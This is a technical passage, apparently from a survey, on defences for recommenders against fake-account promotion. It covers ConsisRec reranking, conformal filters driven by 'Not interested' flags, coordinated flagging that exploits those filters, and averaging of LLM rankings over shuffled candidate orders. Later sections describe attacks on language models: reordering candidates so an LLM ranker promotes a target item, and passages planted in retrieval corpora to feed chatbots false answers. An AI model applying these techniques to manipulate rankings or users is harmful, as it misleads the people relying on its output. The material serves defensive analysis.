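Fake accounts may also support each other. Tang, Wen and Wang found that fake users built by simple rules form clusters in a model's vector space, and that fake users built by optimisation may too. If 60 accounts have nearly the same vectors and lists, hiding some of the links leaves many others that carry the same information.

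Indirect evidence from SGL shows that stability under masking doesn't guarantee safety from promotion attacks. SGL is a recommender trained to give each user and item a similar vector when parts of the graph are missing. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, found that a random attack gave targets between 3.6 and 5 times as much exposure on SGL as on LightGCN on three datasets, and about the same on MovieLens. They attribute this to the way SGL's training spreads vectors apart, which brings unpopular items closer to users. Xie and colleagues, however, found that targets on MovieLens reached fewer users on SGL than on LightGCN, both before and after every attack. Neither study measured ConsisRec's risk scores.

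### How much the risk scores can do

If the test works and fake accounts move three times as far as genuine ones, a genuine user might have a risk score of 0.1 and a fake one 0.3. Their trust weights would then be 0.483 and 0.448, so the fake account would have 93% as much influence as the genuine user. The risk score would have to exceed 3 to bring a trust weight down to 0.1. Whether it gets that high depends on the length of the vectors, because the layer measures absolute distance, and Mo and colleagues don't report typical values. Dividing each distance by the length of the vector would at least make the scores comparable between users.

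The trust weights also start in the wrong place. Mo and colleagues describe 1 as full trust, but their formula can't produce it. A distance is never negative, so a risk score that starts at 0 can't fall below 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5 and σ only rises from there, γ is never more than 0.5. (The maximum with 0 in the formula has no effect, because σ is always below 1.)

This shrinking does harm because it is uneven. Each round halves the vectors again, so even at zero risk the three rounds count for 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as much as the starting vectors, whereas LightGCN weights all four equally. Information from other users' lists arrives only through the rounds, so the layer uses agreement less than its description suggests. Replacing the formula with 2 × (1 − σ(0.7 × r)) would restore full trust at zero risk.

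Another problem is where the trust weights apply. Recommenders usually leave out items that a user already has, so T isn't on Zed's candidate list and the network has no link between Zed and T. Distrusting Zed therefore doesn't weaken T's links, since all of T's supporters are real customers. Distrusting T reduces what T passes on to Ana's vector, but not what T receives from hers, so T would keep all of the 1.30 calculated above.

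### A second recommender trained on the same purchases

ConsisRec discards the base recommender's scores and order, so an item in first place gets the same kind of link as an item in 40th. This is convenient for a shop that can't see the scores, but it loses the base recommender's information about which of the 40 candidates are best. In the shop, D scored 8 for Ana and T scored 3, but the layer treats them the same.

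ConsisRec replaces that judgement with a model trained on purchase records. Mo and colleagues write that it relies solely on the candidate lists, but its training loss also requires each user's purchase history. A shop can supply this from its own sales records, but an outside company that sees only the lists can't.

The purchase records may include the attacker's. When the layer trains on Zed's purchases, it pulls Zed's vector towards T and towards A, B, C and D, which real customers also own. This brings T and the real customers closer together, as in the base recommender. You and colleagues warn about this neighbour-to-neighbour spreading, which happens twice if the base recommender is LightGCN. The shop could reduce the risk by training the layer only on records from accounts it has reason to trust.

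Training also gives the layer little direct guidance on how to rank a user's candidates. Each comparison pairs an item the user bought with one they didn't, and Mo and colleagues choose the unbought item only from outside the user's candidate list. Ana owns A, B and C, and her candidates are D, T and E, so F is the only item left. The layer learns that she prefers A, B and C to F. It never compares D with T for her, so their order depends on what it learns from other users.

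### The experiment and what it can show

Mo and colleagues tested ConsisRec in the MovieLens-1M experiment described earlier, a random attack on LightGCN that used 1% fake accounts (about 60) to target five unpopular films. The prepared data and the attack came from ARLib, an open-source library accompanying the survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024).

| | Recall@20 | NDCG@20 |
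|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, no attack | 0.2563 | 0.1996 |
| LightGCN, attacked | 0.2545 | 0.1992 |
| LightGCN, attacked, then ConsisRec | 0.2617 | 0.2043 |

With the layer, recall is 2.11% higher and NDCG is 2.35% higher than LightGCN achieves without an attack. Mo and colleagues conclude that ConsisRec both suppresses the recommendations that the attack introduced and improves accuracy.

The figures support the improvement in accuracy, though Mo and colleagues report only one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs. The figures don't support the claim about suppression. The attack lowered recall by 0.0018 and the layer then raised it by 0.0072, so undoing the attack completely would explain only a quarter of the gain. For NDCG, the attack lowered the score by 0.0004 and the layer raised it by 0.0051, so undoing the attack would explain less than a tenth of the gain.

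Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than repairing the damage, probably from reranking itself. A film reaches the final list only if it is in LightGCN's top 40 and then scores well with a second model. If the two models make different mistakes, requiring a film to score well with both should remove some of each model's mistakes, and would do so equally well without an attacker.

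Image search has used this kind of reranking, though in systems that were not under attack. *Re-ranking Person Re-identification with k-reciprocal Encoding* (2017) describes a method for finding photographs of the same person. For each image, it finds the others that share a place in each other's lists of nearest neighbours, and it treats two images as closer if these sets of neighbours overlap. According to *Understanding Image Retrieval Re-Ranking* (2020), this improves accuracy significantly and has become a common post-processing step.

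Three more runs would help find the source of ConsisRec's gain. The first would apply the layer to LightGCN's lists from the data without fake accounts. If recall rises by about the same amount, the gain has little to do with the attack. The second would replace the 0.7 in the trust formula with 0, which gives everyone the same trust weight and shows whether the risk scores contribute anything. The third would rerank the 40 candidates with a second, ordinary LightGCN trained from a different random start. If that also reaches about 0.26, agreement between lists isn't needed to explain the result.

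None of these runs would show whether the layer protects users from the targets, because that requires measuring the targets' exposure, which Mo and colleagues leave for future work. Other studies also found that accuracy is a poor guide to an attack's effects. Wang and colleagues found that recall stayed stable under a random attack while the targets' exposure rose. *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that adding fake users barely changed the standard accuracy measures, yet only about half of the items on MovieLens users' lists stayed the same, and almost none did on Foursquare, a dataset of visits to places.

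Xie and colleagues' random attack failed, which suggests that there may have been very little exposure to remove. However, they counted only five-star ratings as positive and drew their targets from the whole catalogue, not just from unpopular films. Wang and colleagues, whose code is also part of ARLib, ran a random attack with 1% fake accounts on LightGCN and MovieLens. They reported a hit ratio of 0.2% in the top 50, which would be about 12 of 6,040 users.

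The layer could even have increased the targets' exposure. A user who sees 20 films does not see a target in 30th place, but the target is on the candidate list, so reranking can move it into the top 20, as it did for Dan in the example above. A fair count would include such cases as well as the targets that the layer removed.

Mo and colleagues also leave for future work a second dataset, other base recommenders, stronger attacks and a direct comparison with other defences. They call ConsisRec model-agnostic but have shown it working with only one base recommender. They compare it with Anti-FakeU only by noting that Anti-FakeU lowered accuracy in its own published tests. Mu and colleagues tested Trust-GRS against 12 attacks, whereas ConsisRec has been tested against only the simplest kind. For now, ConsisRec is a promising way to improve recommendation lists, but there is no evidence that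 it protects them from attacks.

### Other ways to rerank from lists

The image-search method is the most similar to ConsisRec, but it combines its new distance measure with the original one, so a strong match can keep its place even if agreement among its neighbours is low. A recommender layer could do the same by combining the agreement score with the item's original rank, which would give Ben a better chance of keeping C.

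The method could also compare users by the overlap of their lists, which needs no purchase records or training. Ana's and Ben's lists share two of the four items that appear on either, an overlap of 0.5. Ana's and Cara's share one of five, an overlap of 0.2, but that one item is T. A successful promotion makes users look more alike than they are, so the layer would treat their lists as better evidence for each other. The published image-search results don't address this, because nobody was planting images to make unrelated lists overlap.

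*ANTIDOTE* (2026) presents Sieve, a reranker for recommenders in which language-model agents search for products and read reviews. Sieve aims to stop an item from rising just because there is more text in its favour. The paper tests this by adding increasing amounts of subjective praise to the reviews of the lowest-ranked item and measuring how far the item climbs. Sieve resisted praise that contained no new information about the product. It doesn't check facts, so it doesn't protect against invented claims. It needs both the reviews and the lists.

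ConsisRec could borrow the principle of not counting the same evidence twice. In the example, T is on four lists, but all four places trace back to Zed's one account. If the layer could detect this, it would count them as one piece of support and T would lose its advantage. The candidate lists don't contain that information, but the purchase records that ConsisRec already uses for training do.

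## Filtering recommendations to a guaranteed level of unwanted content

Many platforms let users flag recommendations they dislike by clicking "Not interested" or "Report". *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) uses these clicks to filter the output of any trained recommender. The platform sets a limit on the share of recommendations that users flag, and the method guarantees that the share will stay within that limit on average.

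The method limits the unwanted items people see, whatever the cause, but does not detect attacks. It depends on people flagging items, so if Ana, Ben and Cara all see T because of Zed's fake account and none of them flags it, the filter does nothing. People who flag in bad faith can also make the filter stricter for everyone.

### Removing items and refilling the list

De Toni and colleagues define the risk of a list as the share of its items that the user flags. If Ana sees 20 items and flags one, the list's risk is 0.05.

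The filter needs a score for each user-item pair, with higher scores for items the user is less likely to flag. It removes all items that score below a threshold λ, and a ranker then picks the top K from the rest. The base recommender's own scores can be used, but they put T above E for Ana. A separate estimate of the chance that Ana won't flag an item can put E above T. If the estimate is 0.99 for D, 0.90 for T and 0.98 for E, a threshold of 0.95 removes only T, and Ana sees D and E.

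Removal can leave a user with a short list or none at all. De Toni and colleagues therefore offer a second version, replacement, which adds to the pool items that the user has already watched and not flagged, before the ranker picks the top K. The user must have watched more than a set share of an item for it to qualify. Replacement suits things people come back to, such as videos, songs or coffee, but not things they rarely buy again, such as sofas.

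The platform needs to read scores, collect flags and, for replacement, keep each user's history. It doesn't need to retrain anything.

### Setting the threshold with 999 users

The platform sets the threshold on a calibration set, which is user feedback that it held out from training. For each possible threshold, it works out the list that every calibration user would get and averages the risks of those lists. Call this average R(λ). With n calibration users and a limit of α, the platform uses the lowest threshold for which

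n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 users and a limit of 0.01, this becomes 0.999 × R(λ) + 0.001 ≤ 0.01, so the measured risk must be at most 0.00901.

After multiplying the rule by 1,000, the sum of the 999 calibration users' risks, plus 1, must be no more than 10, so the risks can add up to at most 9. If every list has 20 items, each flagged item adds 0.05, so these users can have at most 180 flagged items among their 19,980 recommended items.

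The extra 1 is the next user's risk in the worst case, where that user flags everything. It makes little difference when the calibration set is large. With a limit of 0.01 and 99 users, however, the risks must add up to 0. With fewer than 99 users, no threshold meets the limit, and the platform has to use the strictest setting available.

### Why the limit holds on average

The rule comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Their method extends conformal prediction, which limits how often a set of predicted answers misses the right one, to other kinds of error. Applied to recommendations, their theorem states that the expected risk of a new user's list is at most α if four conditions hold:

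- The calibration users and the new user are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.
- Raising the threshold never raises any user's risk. (The theorem also needs a technical condition on how the risk behaves where it jumps.)
- The strictest threshold brings every user's risk down to α or less.
- The risk has a fixed maximum, which is 1 here.

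To prove the guarantee, suppose the platform knew the risks of all 1,000 users, including the new one, and chose the lowest threshold at which those risks add up to no more than 10. Each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new user, so the new user's expected risk at that threshold is at most 10/1,000, or 0.01. In reality the platform doesn't know the new user's risk, so it assumes the worst. The resulting threshold is the same or stricter, and a stricter threshold never raises anyone's risk.

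The limit holds even when the scores are poor, but the filter then has to remove more harmless items to meet it. The rule also isn't needlessly strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the users are independent draws and the filter has to remove anything, the expected risk is usually at least α − 2/(n + 1), which is 0.008 in the example.

The guarantee covers an average, so a platform can meet a limit of 0.01 in very different ways. One user in five might have a single unwanted item in a list of 20, or one user in a hundred might have nothing but unwanted items while everyone else has none.

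*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. A platform has only one such set, so its error may exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a model that marks tumours in images, with a limit of 0.1 and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits, the error averaged 0.0987 with a standard deviation of 0.0114, so many splits exceeded the limit. A platform that needs more certainty should aim below its real limit.

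### When a stricter filter raises the risk

The second condition is a problem. De Toni and colleagues argue that removing items can't increase a list's risk, but this is wrong when risk is the share of unwanted items, because removing harmless items leaves the unwanted ones in a shorter list. In one of their own examples, a user has four candidates, one that scores 5 and three that score 1, and flags only the first. Without a filter, the risk is 1/4. A threshold of 3 removes the three harmless items and leaves the unwanted one, raising the risk to 1.

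Replacement has the same weakness. When the filter removes a harmless item, the ranker may replace it with a new one from further down the list, and the user may flag that one.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the second condition, the expected risk can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit is set. They fix this by counting each user's risk at a given threshold as the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. The user in the example would then be counted as having a risk of 1 even with no filter. This fix restores the guarantee, but the filter may be much stricter than necessary. De Toni and colleagues mention it in a footnote about risks that depend on the order of a list.

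Statisticians are still working on better repairs. One option is to average the users' risks first and then, for each threshold, take the highest average at that threshold or any above it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that this never gives a higher curve than adjusting each user separately, but Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof that it works holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the monotonicity condition with stability, which roughly means that leaving out one user hardly changes the result. *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (2025) covers systems that first retrieve items and then rank them, as De Toni and colleagues' system does.

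A builder can also design the filter to avoid the problem. The filter starts from the K items the user would see without it and replaces each one it removes with a safe old item. If no safe items are left, the place stays empty, and the number of flagged items is still divided by K. A stricter threshold then cannot increase the number of flagged items, and the number of places stays the same.

### How much protection this gives against an attack

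The limit applies to flags, not to target exposure, so an attack can succeed without exceeding it. One flagged item in a list of 20 gives a risk of 0.05. With a limit of 0.01, an attacker could put a target on a fifth of all lists even if everyone who saw it flagged it, because the average risk would be 0.05/5 = 0.01. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack on LightGCN reached 6.6% of users. If each of those users had flagged one item, the average risk would have been 0.0033, and the filter would not have had to remove anything.

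Most people don't flag everything they dislike, which lets the attacker put the target on even more lists. If one in ten of the people who see the target flag it, the target can appear on every list and add only 0.005 to the average.

If an attack changes people's lists after calibration, new users are no longer exchangeable with the calibration users, and the guarantee does not hold until the platform recalibrates. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound how far the risk can then exceed the limit, but their bound sums a measure of how much each calibration user differs from the new user. With 999 calibration users, a difference of 0.001 for each is enough to make the bound useless.

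A platform that wants to stop promotion of a particular kind of item should therefore measure exposure to those items separately. The filter is more useful as a backstop for harm that users recognise and report, including harm from causes that no attack detectors are designed to catch.

### Removal and replacement on Kuaishou data

De Toni and colleagues tested the filter on KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, and presented the results at the RecSys conference in September 2025. They know of no other public dataset with realistic "Not interested" feedback on individual videos.

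Only about 29% of users flagged at least one video in the month that KuaiRand covers. Of those users, 60% flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the videos they saw, and 96% flagged fewer than one in a hundred. People watched flagged videos for about as long as other videos, so a recommender that maximises watch time won't necessarily avoid unwanted ones.

The experiment used data on 5,657 users, about 118,000 videos and more than three million views. De Toni and colleagues tested the filter with scores from each of four existing recommendation models, and used another model to rank the remaining videos by predicted watch time. They used 15% of the single views for calibration and another 15% for testing, with lists of 20 videos.

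With all four models, removal and replacement both reduced flagged videos by at least as much as the platform asked for. But the cost was high:

| | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged videos | Within the limit, often well below it | Within the limit if watch time screens the refills |
| NDCG@20 | Falls sharply as lists shrink | Falls less |
| Recall@20 | Falls | Falls |
| List length | Often below 20 | Nearer 20, but refills can run out |

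Replacement can't restore recall because a video the user has already watched takes the place of a new one they might have wanted. Some of the loss in NDCG from replacement may come from the experimental set-up, which ranked old videos by how long the user first watched them instead of making a new prediction. To eliminate all flagged videos, the filter had to remove or replace every item on the list.

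Two of the four models, SiReN and SIGFormer, needed more replacements than the other two to reach the same risk, even though they learn from negative feedback as well as positive. De Toni and colleagues suggest that there were too few flags for these two models to learn from. LightGCL, a graph model that ignores flags, worked best.

### Why refills need screening

The guarantee for replacement assumes that users never flag an old video they didn't flag before. When De Toni and colleagues refilled lists with any unflagged old video, the risk went over the limit.

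Their data suggests why. In about 0.11% of repeat views, the user flagged a video that they had not flagged the first time. Most users flag less than 0.1% of everything they see, so without screening, a previously seen video is about as likely to be flagged as an ordinary recommendation. Swapping one for the other may therefore not reduce the risk.

Most of these late flags were on videos that the user had skipped. In at least three-quarters of such cases, the user's first watch time was zero. A missing flag on a skipped video shows only that the user didn't bother to click. Requiring some watch time brought the risk back within the limit. Requiring the user to have watched half or all of the video also worked, but it left fewer refills, so the results were closer to those of plain removal.

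A shop would need an equivalent of watch time. A customer who bought coffee twice probably doesn't mind seeing it again, but one who scrolled past it may never have noticed it.

### Limiting the damage to good recommendations

The filter limits unwanted items but not the loss of wanted ones. Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions*, apply the same kind of guarantee to that loss. Their layer takes a proposed change to each user's list and shows the changed list with probability p, and the original otherwise. It uses calibration users to choose p so that the average harm stays within a set limit. Harm means a fall in recall, or in a score that rewards relevant items and penalises irrelevant ones.

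The paper introduces a rule that allows a higher p for the same harm limit. Suppose there are two calibration users and the limit is 0.4. If the change harms one user by 1 and the other by 0, both the new rule and a simpler one set p to 0.6. If it harms each user by 0.5, the simpler rule still gives 0.6, but the new rule gives 0.7. Over six datasets and three base recommenders, the new rule raised the average score from about 0.172 to 0.183. Average harm rose from 0.0111 to 0.0125, still within the limit of 0.02.

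A defender could use this method to cap the accuracy cost of a reranker such as ConsisRec. Using it on De Toni and colleagues' filter is harder, because a user who gets the original list also gets the unwanted items. If p has to be low to protect recall, the limit on flags may no longer hold. Qiao and colleagues point out that their guarantee doesn't cover unobserved feedback or users' reactions to items moving to new positions. Unobserved feedback also affects tests of the flag filter, since users can't flag a video that the old system never showed them.

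### How ten users can use up the limit

One threshold for everyone gives heavy flaggers a lot of influence. In the 2025 experiment, people who rarely flagged anything got a larger reduction in unwanted videos than the platform had asked for, because the heavy flaggers had pushed the threshold up. People can also flag heavily on purpose to raise the threshold. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) audited the method for this weakness.

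The risks of the 999 calibration users can add up to at most 9. A user who flags an entire list has a risk of 1.

| Users who flag everything | Total risk left for everyone else | Flags left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 180 |
| 1 | 8 | 160 |
| 5 | 4 | 80 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | None | No threshold qualifies |

The audit gives a general formula. If a of the n calibration users coordinate, and the average risk of their lists is r, the expected risk for everyone else is at most

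α − a × r/(n + 1)

or zero if that is negative. With ten users who flag everything, this is 0.01 − 10/1,000 = 0. (The table reaches zero at nine because it includes the extra 1 for the next user.) The filter responds by removing or replacing almost everything that anyone might flag.

Unlike a shilling attack, this needs no fake profiles or purchases. The group's members can be real people using a button as the platform provides it.

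Flagging at random is a poor strategy, though, because the group's flags count only while the flagged items are still on its members' lists. If the group flags items that the filter already rates as risky, a slightly stricter threshold removes those items and the group loses its influence. The group would do the most damage by flagging the items that the filter rates safest, since those are removed last.

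### What coordinated flagging did on Kuaishou

The audit used the same data and the LightGCL model. It converted up to 1% of the calibration users into a coordinated group, whose members flagged 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the videos they saw. They chose the videos in one of five ways: by lowest estimated risk, by most likes, by highest position on their lists, by a chosen category, or at random.

A group of 1% of users cut other users' NDCG by up to 20%. The strongest attack was to flag the videos with the lowest estimated risk, which requires access to scores that platforms normally hide. Methods that use only visible information did little harm at low flagging rates, but all methods caused noticeable losses when members flagged 10% of what they saw.

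Very small groups also had an effect. In one test the group was 0.2% of users, about eight people, and the platform had asked for a 25% reduction in unwanted videos. When the eight flagged the lowest-risk tenth of their videos, NDCG fell by about 10% and recall by about 60%. When they flagged the most-liked tenth instead, the losses were about 2% and 10%. (The audit's formula subtracts one score from the other without dividing by the original, so these seem to be percentage points.)

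The effect is so large because genuine users flag so little. Suppose they flag 0.2% of what they see, roughly the rate the audit measured in two video categories. A 25% reduction then means a limit of 0.15%. If a group making up 1% of users flags 10% of its members' lists, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the average and leaves 0.05% for everyone else, which is a 75% cut instead of the requested 25%. The effect can grow as the filter tightens, because the low-risk videos that the group flagged make up a growing share of what remains on its members' lists.

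Unwanted content fell sharply for everyone else, so a team that watches only the flag rate would think the filter was doing unusually well. But the videos that replaced the missing ones made the recommendations worse. In the worst case, 80% of recommendations were videos the user had already seen. A platform should therefore monitor the share of repeats as well as flags.

Repeats could also lead to more repeats, even if no one acts in bad faith. According to the audit, some people click "Not interested" because they are tired of seeing the same things. If the filter fills their lists with repeats and they flag those, it becomes stricter and adds more.

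### Why the group could not suppress a category

The audit also tested whether a group could hide a category of videos from everyone else by flagging everything in it. It compared this group with one that flagged the same number of videos at random. The category lost about the same amount of exposure in both cases, because the threshold depends on how many items users flag, not on which ones.

This reassuring result holds only while the scores stay fixed. The audit used an already trained model that doesn't learn from flags. If a platform trains its risk estimates on flags, mass flagging of one category could directly lower the scores of those videos.

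A stricter filter can also hurt some categories more than others, even when nobody targets them. The audit compared two categories that users flagged equally often, about 0.2% of the time. When the platform asked for half as much unwanted content, one category lost almost 30% of its exposure and the other hardly changed, because the model gave them different risk scores. A group that wanted to harm the category that lost exposure might therefore succeed just by making the filter stricter overall.

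### A separate threshold for each user

The audit's proposed remedy is to calibrate a threshold for each user from that user's own feedback, so a person who flags everything affects only their own recommendations.

Against the strongest attack, with 1% of users in the group, personal thresholds improved other users' NDCG by up to about 0.3 and recall by up to about 0.4 compared with a shared threshold. Repeats fell by about 99%. The filter still met its targets and changed only about 1.5 videos in a list of 20.

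Some of that gain probably has little to do with the attack. Most people flag so little that a personal threshold hardly needs to filter anything for them, whether or not anyone is flagging in bad faith. The audit compares the two kinds of threshold only under attack, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better protection and how much from fitting the filter to each user.

The main difficulty is that the calibration rule now applies to each user separately, so a limit of 1% needs at least 99 observations from that user, and a limit of 0.1% needs 999. The KuaiRand experiment had roughly 530 views per user, and 15% of that is about 80. With 80 observations the lowest possible limit is 1/81, or about 1.2%, but most of these users flag less than 0.1% of what they see. For users with so little data, the theorem does not guarantee the good results in the audit, which come from one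 experiment.

It is also unclear what counts as an observation. The audit's formula for personal thresholds averages the risk of the same list over and over, which adds no information. To apply the theorem properly, a platform would need separate lists for the same user, such as lists from different days. A limit of 0.01 would then require 99 lists, or nearly 2,000 recommendations, and the user's tastes would have to stay the same throughout.

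New users have no history, so the audit suggests starting them with a preset threshold or one borrowed from friends or people who behave similarly. Borrowing a threshold brings back some of the original weakness, because a coordinated group could try to become the people new users resemble.

### Remedies that need less history

A simpler option is to limit how much any one person can contribute to a shared threshold. The theorem works for any risk with a fixed maximum, so a platform could count every risk above 0.1 as 0.1. In the example, the extra 1 in the rule also becomes 0.1, so the calibration users' risks can add up to 9.9. Ten people who flag everything use up at most 1 of that instead of all of it. This weakens the guarantee, because a genuine user whose whole list is unwanted counts the same as one who flags two items in 20.

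Neither De Toni paper tests such a cap, and the right level depends on how often people flag content. On Kuaishou, with about 4,000 calibration users and a limit of 0.15%, their risks can add up to only about 6. With a cap of 0.1, forty people could still account for 4 of that 6, so the cap would have to be much lower.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) presents a method for classifiers that divides the calibration data into separate parts, calibrates on each, and keeps an answer only if most of the calibrations include it. A recommender could similarly set a threshold on each part and show an item only if it passes most of them.

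This works badly for rare flags. If the platform splits the 999 users into nine groups of 111, the risks in each group can add up to at most 0.01 × 112 − 1 = 0.12, which allows two flags among 2,220 places. Five people who flag everything, one in each of five groups, could control the majority. With a single calibration set, the same five people would still leave room for 80 flags from everyone else. Larger groups would help against a handful of bad accounts, but not against a fixed percentage of users spread evenly across the groups, because every group would contain the same share of them.

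## Querying the ranker several times to find unstable results

A defender who can send the base recommender extra requests can look for unstable results without waiting for people to flag items. The defender changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the candidates, and ranks them again. After a few repeats, the post-processing layer either averages the rankings or demotes the items whose positions changed most.

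Averaging works if the ranker makes different mistakes each time. Demotion works only if manipulated items move more than genuine ones, and many don't.

### Combining three rankings

Suppose the shop adds a new item, G, and asks a language model to rank the five items that Ana doesn't own. It asks three times and lists the items in a different order each time. The model puts them in these places:

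| | D | E | F | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Second run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Third run | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean rank | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| Gap between best and worst place | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

With only the first run, Ana would see T and D. Sorting by mean rank gives D, E, F, T, G, so she sees D and E instead.

A layer can also demote unstable items. If it scores each item by its mean rank plus half its gap, T scores 5.33 and G scores 5.17, so T drops to last place. An honest item with the same three ranks would drop just as far.

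*Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this procedure to language models that rank whole lists. It uses the order that disagrees with the runs on the fewest pairs of items, instead of the mean rank. For Ana that is again D, E, F, T, G, which disagrees with the three runs on 5 of 30 comparisons. The paper proves that this method finds the true ranking, given enough runs, if every run gets some pairs right and orders the other items at random. A mistake that recurs in every run doesn't meet that condition and remains in the combined ranking.

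In their tests on sorting tasks and search results, five orders gave on average 67% of the improvement that twenty gave.

### How far position alone can promote an item

The order of the candidates matters because a language model processes them as a sequence, although the shop intends them as an unordered set. Zhang, Cheng and Chen treat this as a security problem in *Ranked by Position* (July 2026). Their attacker uses a ranking service that accepts an ordered list of candidates. The attacker can't change the items or the model, but can submit the same list in up to 50 random orders and keep the result that is best for the target.

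The main test used 300 lists of 25 candidates and Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model trained further to rank films. The target in each list was an item with no record of the user later choosing it. The attack raised the target by 3.3 places on average. For 12.0% of targets, it produced a top-five place even though the target's average place was lower. This happened to 2.3% of targets with a single random order and 9.0% with ten orders.

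The effect was larger on Amazon products. Across eight models, the share of targets that moved into the top five was 10–15% for films, 23–39% for fashion and 43–57% for books. Zhang and colleagues suggest that position matters more when item descriptions are less informative. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to today's strongest models, though size made no consistent difference among the eight.

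Position also affected a film's rank more than a simple change to the text did. Moving a film to a favourable position raised it by 1.86 places, while adding the user's favourite genre to its description raised it by 0.33. Telling the model to ignore the order didn't help, as the attack's success stayed between 12.0% and 13.0% across five wordings of the instruction.

Most shops build the list themselves, so a seller can't choose its order. A shop that accepts lists from outside can stop an attacker from choosing the order by shuffling each list before ranking it, which requires no extra calls to the ranker. The remaining problem is that Ana's recommendations depend on the random shuffle.

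### What averaging recovers and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues compared averaging over 20 orders with other remedies on the film data:

| | NDCG@10 | Targets newly in the top five | Calls per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, no defence | 0.829 | 12.0% | 1 |
| Average over 20 orders | 0.848 | About 0 (inferred) | 20 |
| Score each item singly | 0.763 | 0 | 25 short ones |
| Retrain on shuffled lists | 0.849 | 11.7% | 1 |
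| Retrain with a penalty for inconsistency | 0.777 | 0.7% | 1 |
| Retrain with a design that ignores order | 0.784 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging is the only remedy in the table that both improves accuracy and appears to stop the attack. Zhang and colleagues inferred the effect on the attack from how the averaged scores behaved, and did not rerun the attack against the averaged ranking.

Scoring items one at a time completely removes the effect of order, but accuracy falls because the model can no longer compare candidates with each other. This method takes more calls than averaging, but not necessarily more input. If every prompt includes 20 films from the user's history, scoring 25 candidates separately takes 525 film entries in total, while averaging over 20 full lists takes 900, compared with 45 for one ordinary call.

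A defender who can retrain the model does the extra work once instead of on every request. Training on shuffled lists alone improved accuracy but hardly affected the attack. The penalty for inconsistency makes the model give the same candidates similar scores in two different orders. The last design in the table comes from *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), which gives all candidates the same position number and restricts how the model compares them. The paper points out that averaging leaves the model itself dependent on order, so the shop has to make the extra calls on every request.

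Averaging rankings over even a few shuffled candidate orders reduces instability but does not remove it. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, averaged over three shuffled orders, then repeated the whole procedure to measure how much the result still changed. For Llama-3.2-3B on film data, two rankings of the same candidates disagreed on about 18% of pairs without averaging and 13% with it. Another method, which repeatedly picks the best item, removes it and reshuffles the rest, reduced disagreement to about 9% but needs 25 sequential calls.

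Bito and colleagues also show that a more stable ranking isn't always better. STELLA, a correction method they adapted to ranking whole lists, put a relevant item in the top five most often for all three models on both datasets. But its rankings were the least stable, and with Llama on the film dataset they ordered about 44% of pairs differently.

### Whether a few runs can show which lists need help

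Averaging takes a lot of compute, so a shop might rank each list twice and do more runs only when the two results differ. Du (2026) tested this idea in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, using two language models and two datasets, one of films and one of short videos. For each list, Du measured how much the ranking changed between two input orders, and then how much it changed across four new ones.

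The first measurement predicted the second poorly, with a correlation between −0.06 and 0.28 across the four combinations of model and dataset. When the four orders included the original two, the correlation rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 because the two measurements then shared data. A builder who checks an instability score against runs used to compute it will therefore greatly overestimate how well it works. Using four orders instead of two for the first measurement clearly helped in only one of the four combinations.

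The first measurement predicted how far averaging would move a list, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.43, but not whether the move would improve it. Du judged improvement by how fairly the list divided its top places between popular and less popular relevant items. By that standard, averaging improved rankings of films and worsened rankings of short videos.

Zhang and colleagues found that stability is more informative about a whole model. Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, those with less stable rankings were much easier to attack (a correlation of −0.97, or −0.78 after allowing for differences between datasets). They measured stability over 2,000 candidate lists, which averages out the noise in individual lists. A shop can use this kind of test to choose between models, but two runs on Ana's list don't show whether her recommendations are safe.

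### Demoting unstable items with ProGRank

The most developed defence that penalises instability comes from document retrieval. Many chatbots search a collection of texts and answer from the passages they find, so an attacker can plant a passage that ranks highly for a particular question and contains a false answer. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) reranks the passages before the chatbot uses them.

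The search model turns the question and each passage into vectors and scores how well they match, much as a recommender does with users and items. ProGRank repeats the scoring about 20 times. Each time, it hides random words in the passage, switches off random parts of the model, or both. It then calculates the gradient of the score, which shows how the score would respond to small changes in the model's parameters. To save time, it calculates this for only one small group of parameters.

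ProGRank is based on the idea that a passage an attacker has tuned to one question may depend on a few words. When ProGRank hides those words, the gradient changes sharply. A passage that is relevant throughout should give similar gradients each time.

ProGRank measures this in two ways. The first is consistency:

consistency = (length of the average gradient) / √(average squared length of the gradients)

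If two runs both give the gradient (1, 0), consistency is 1. If they give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71, so consistency is 0.71. The penalty is −ln(consistency), which is 0 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

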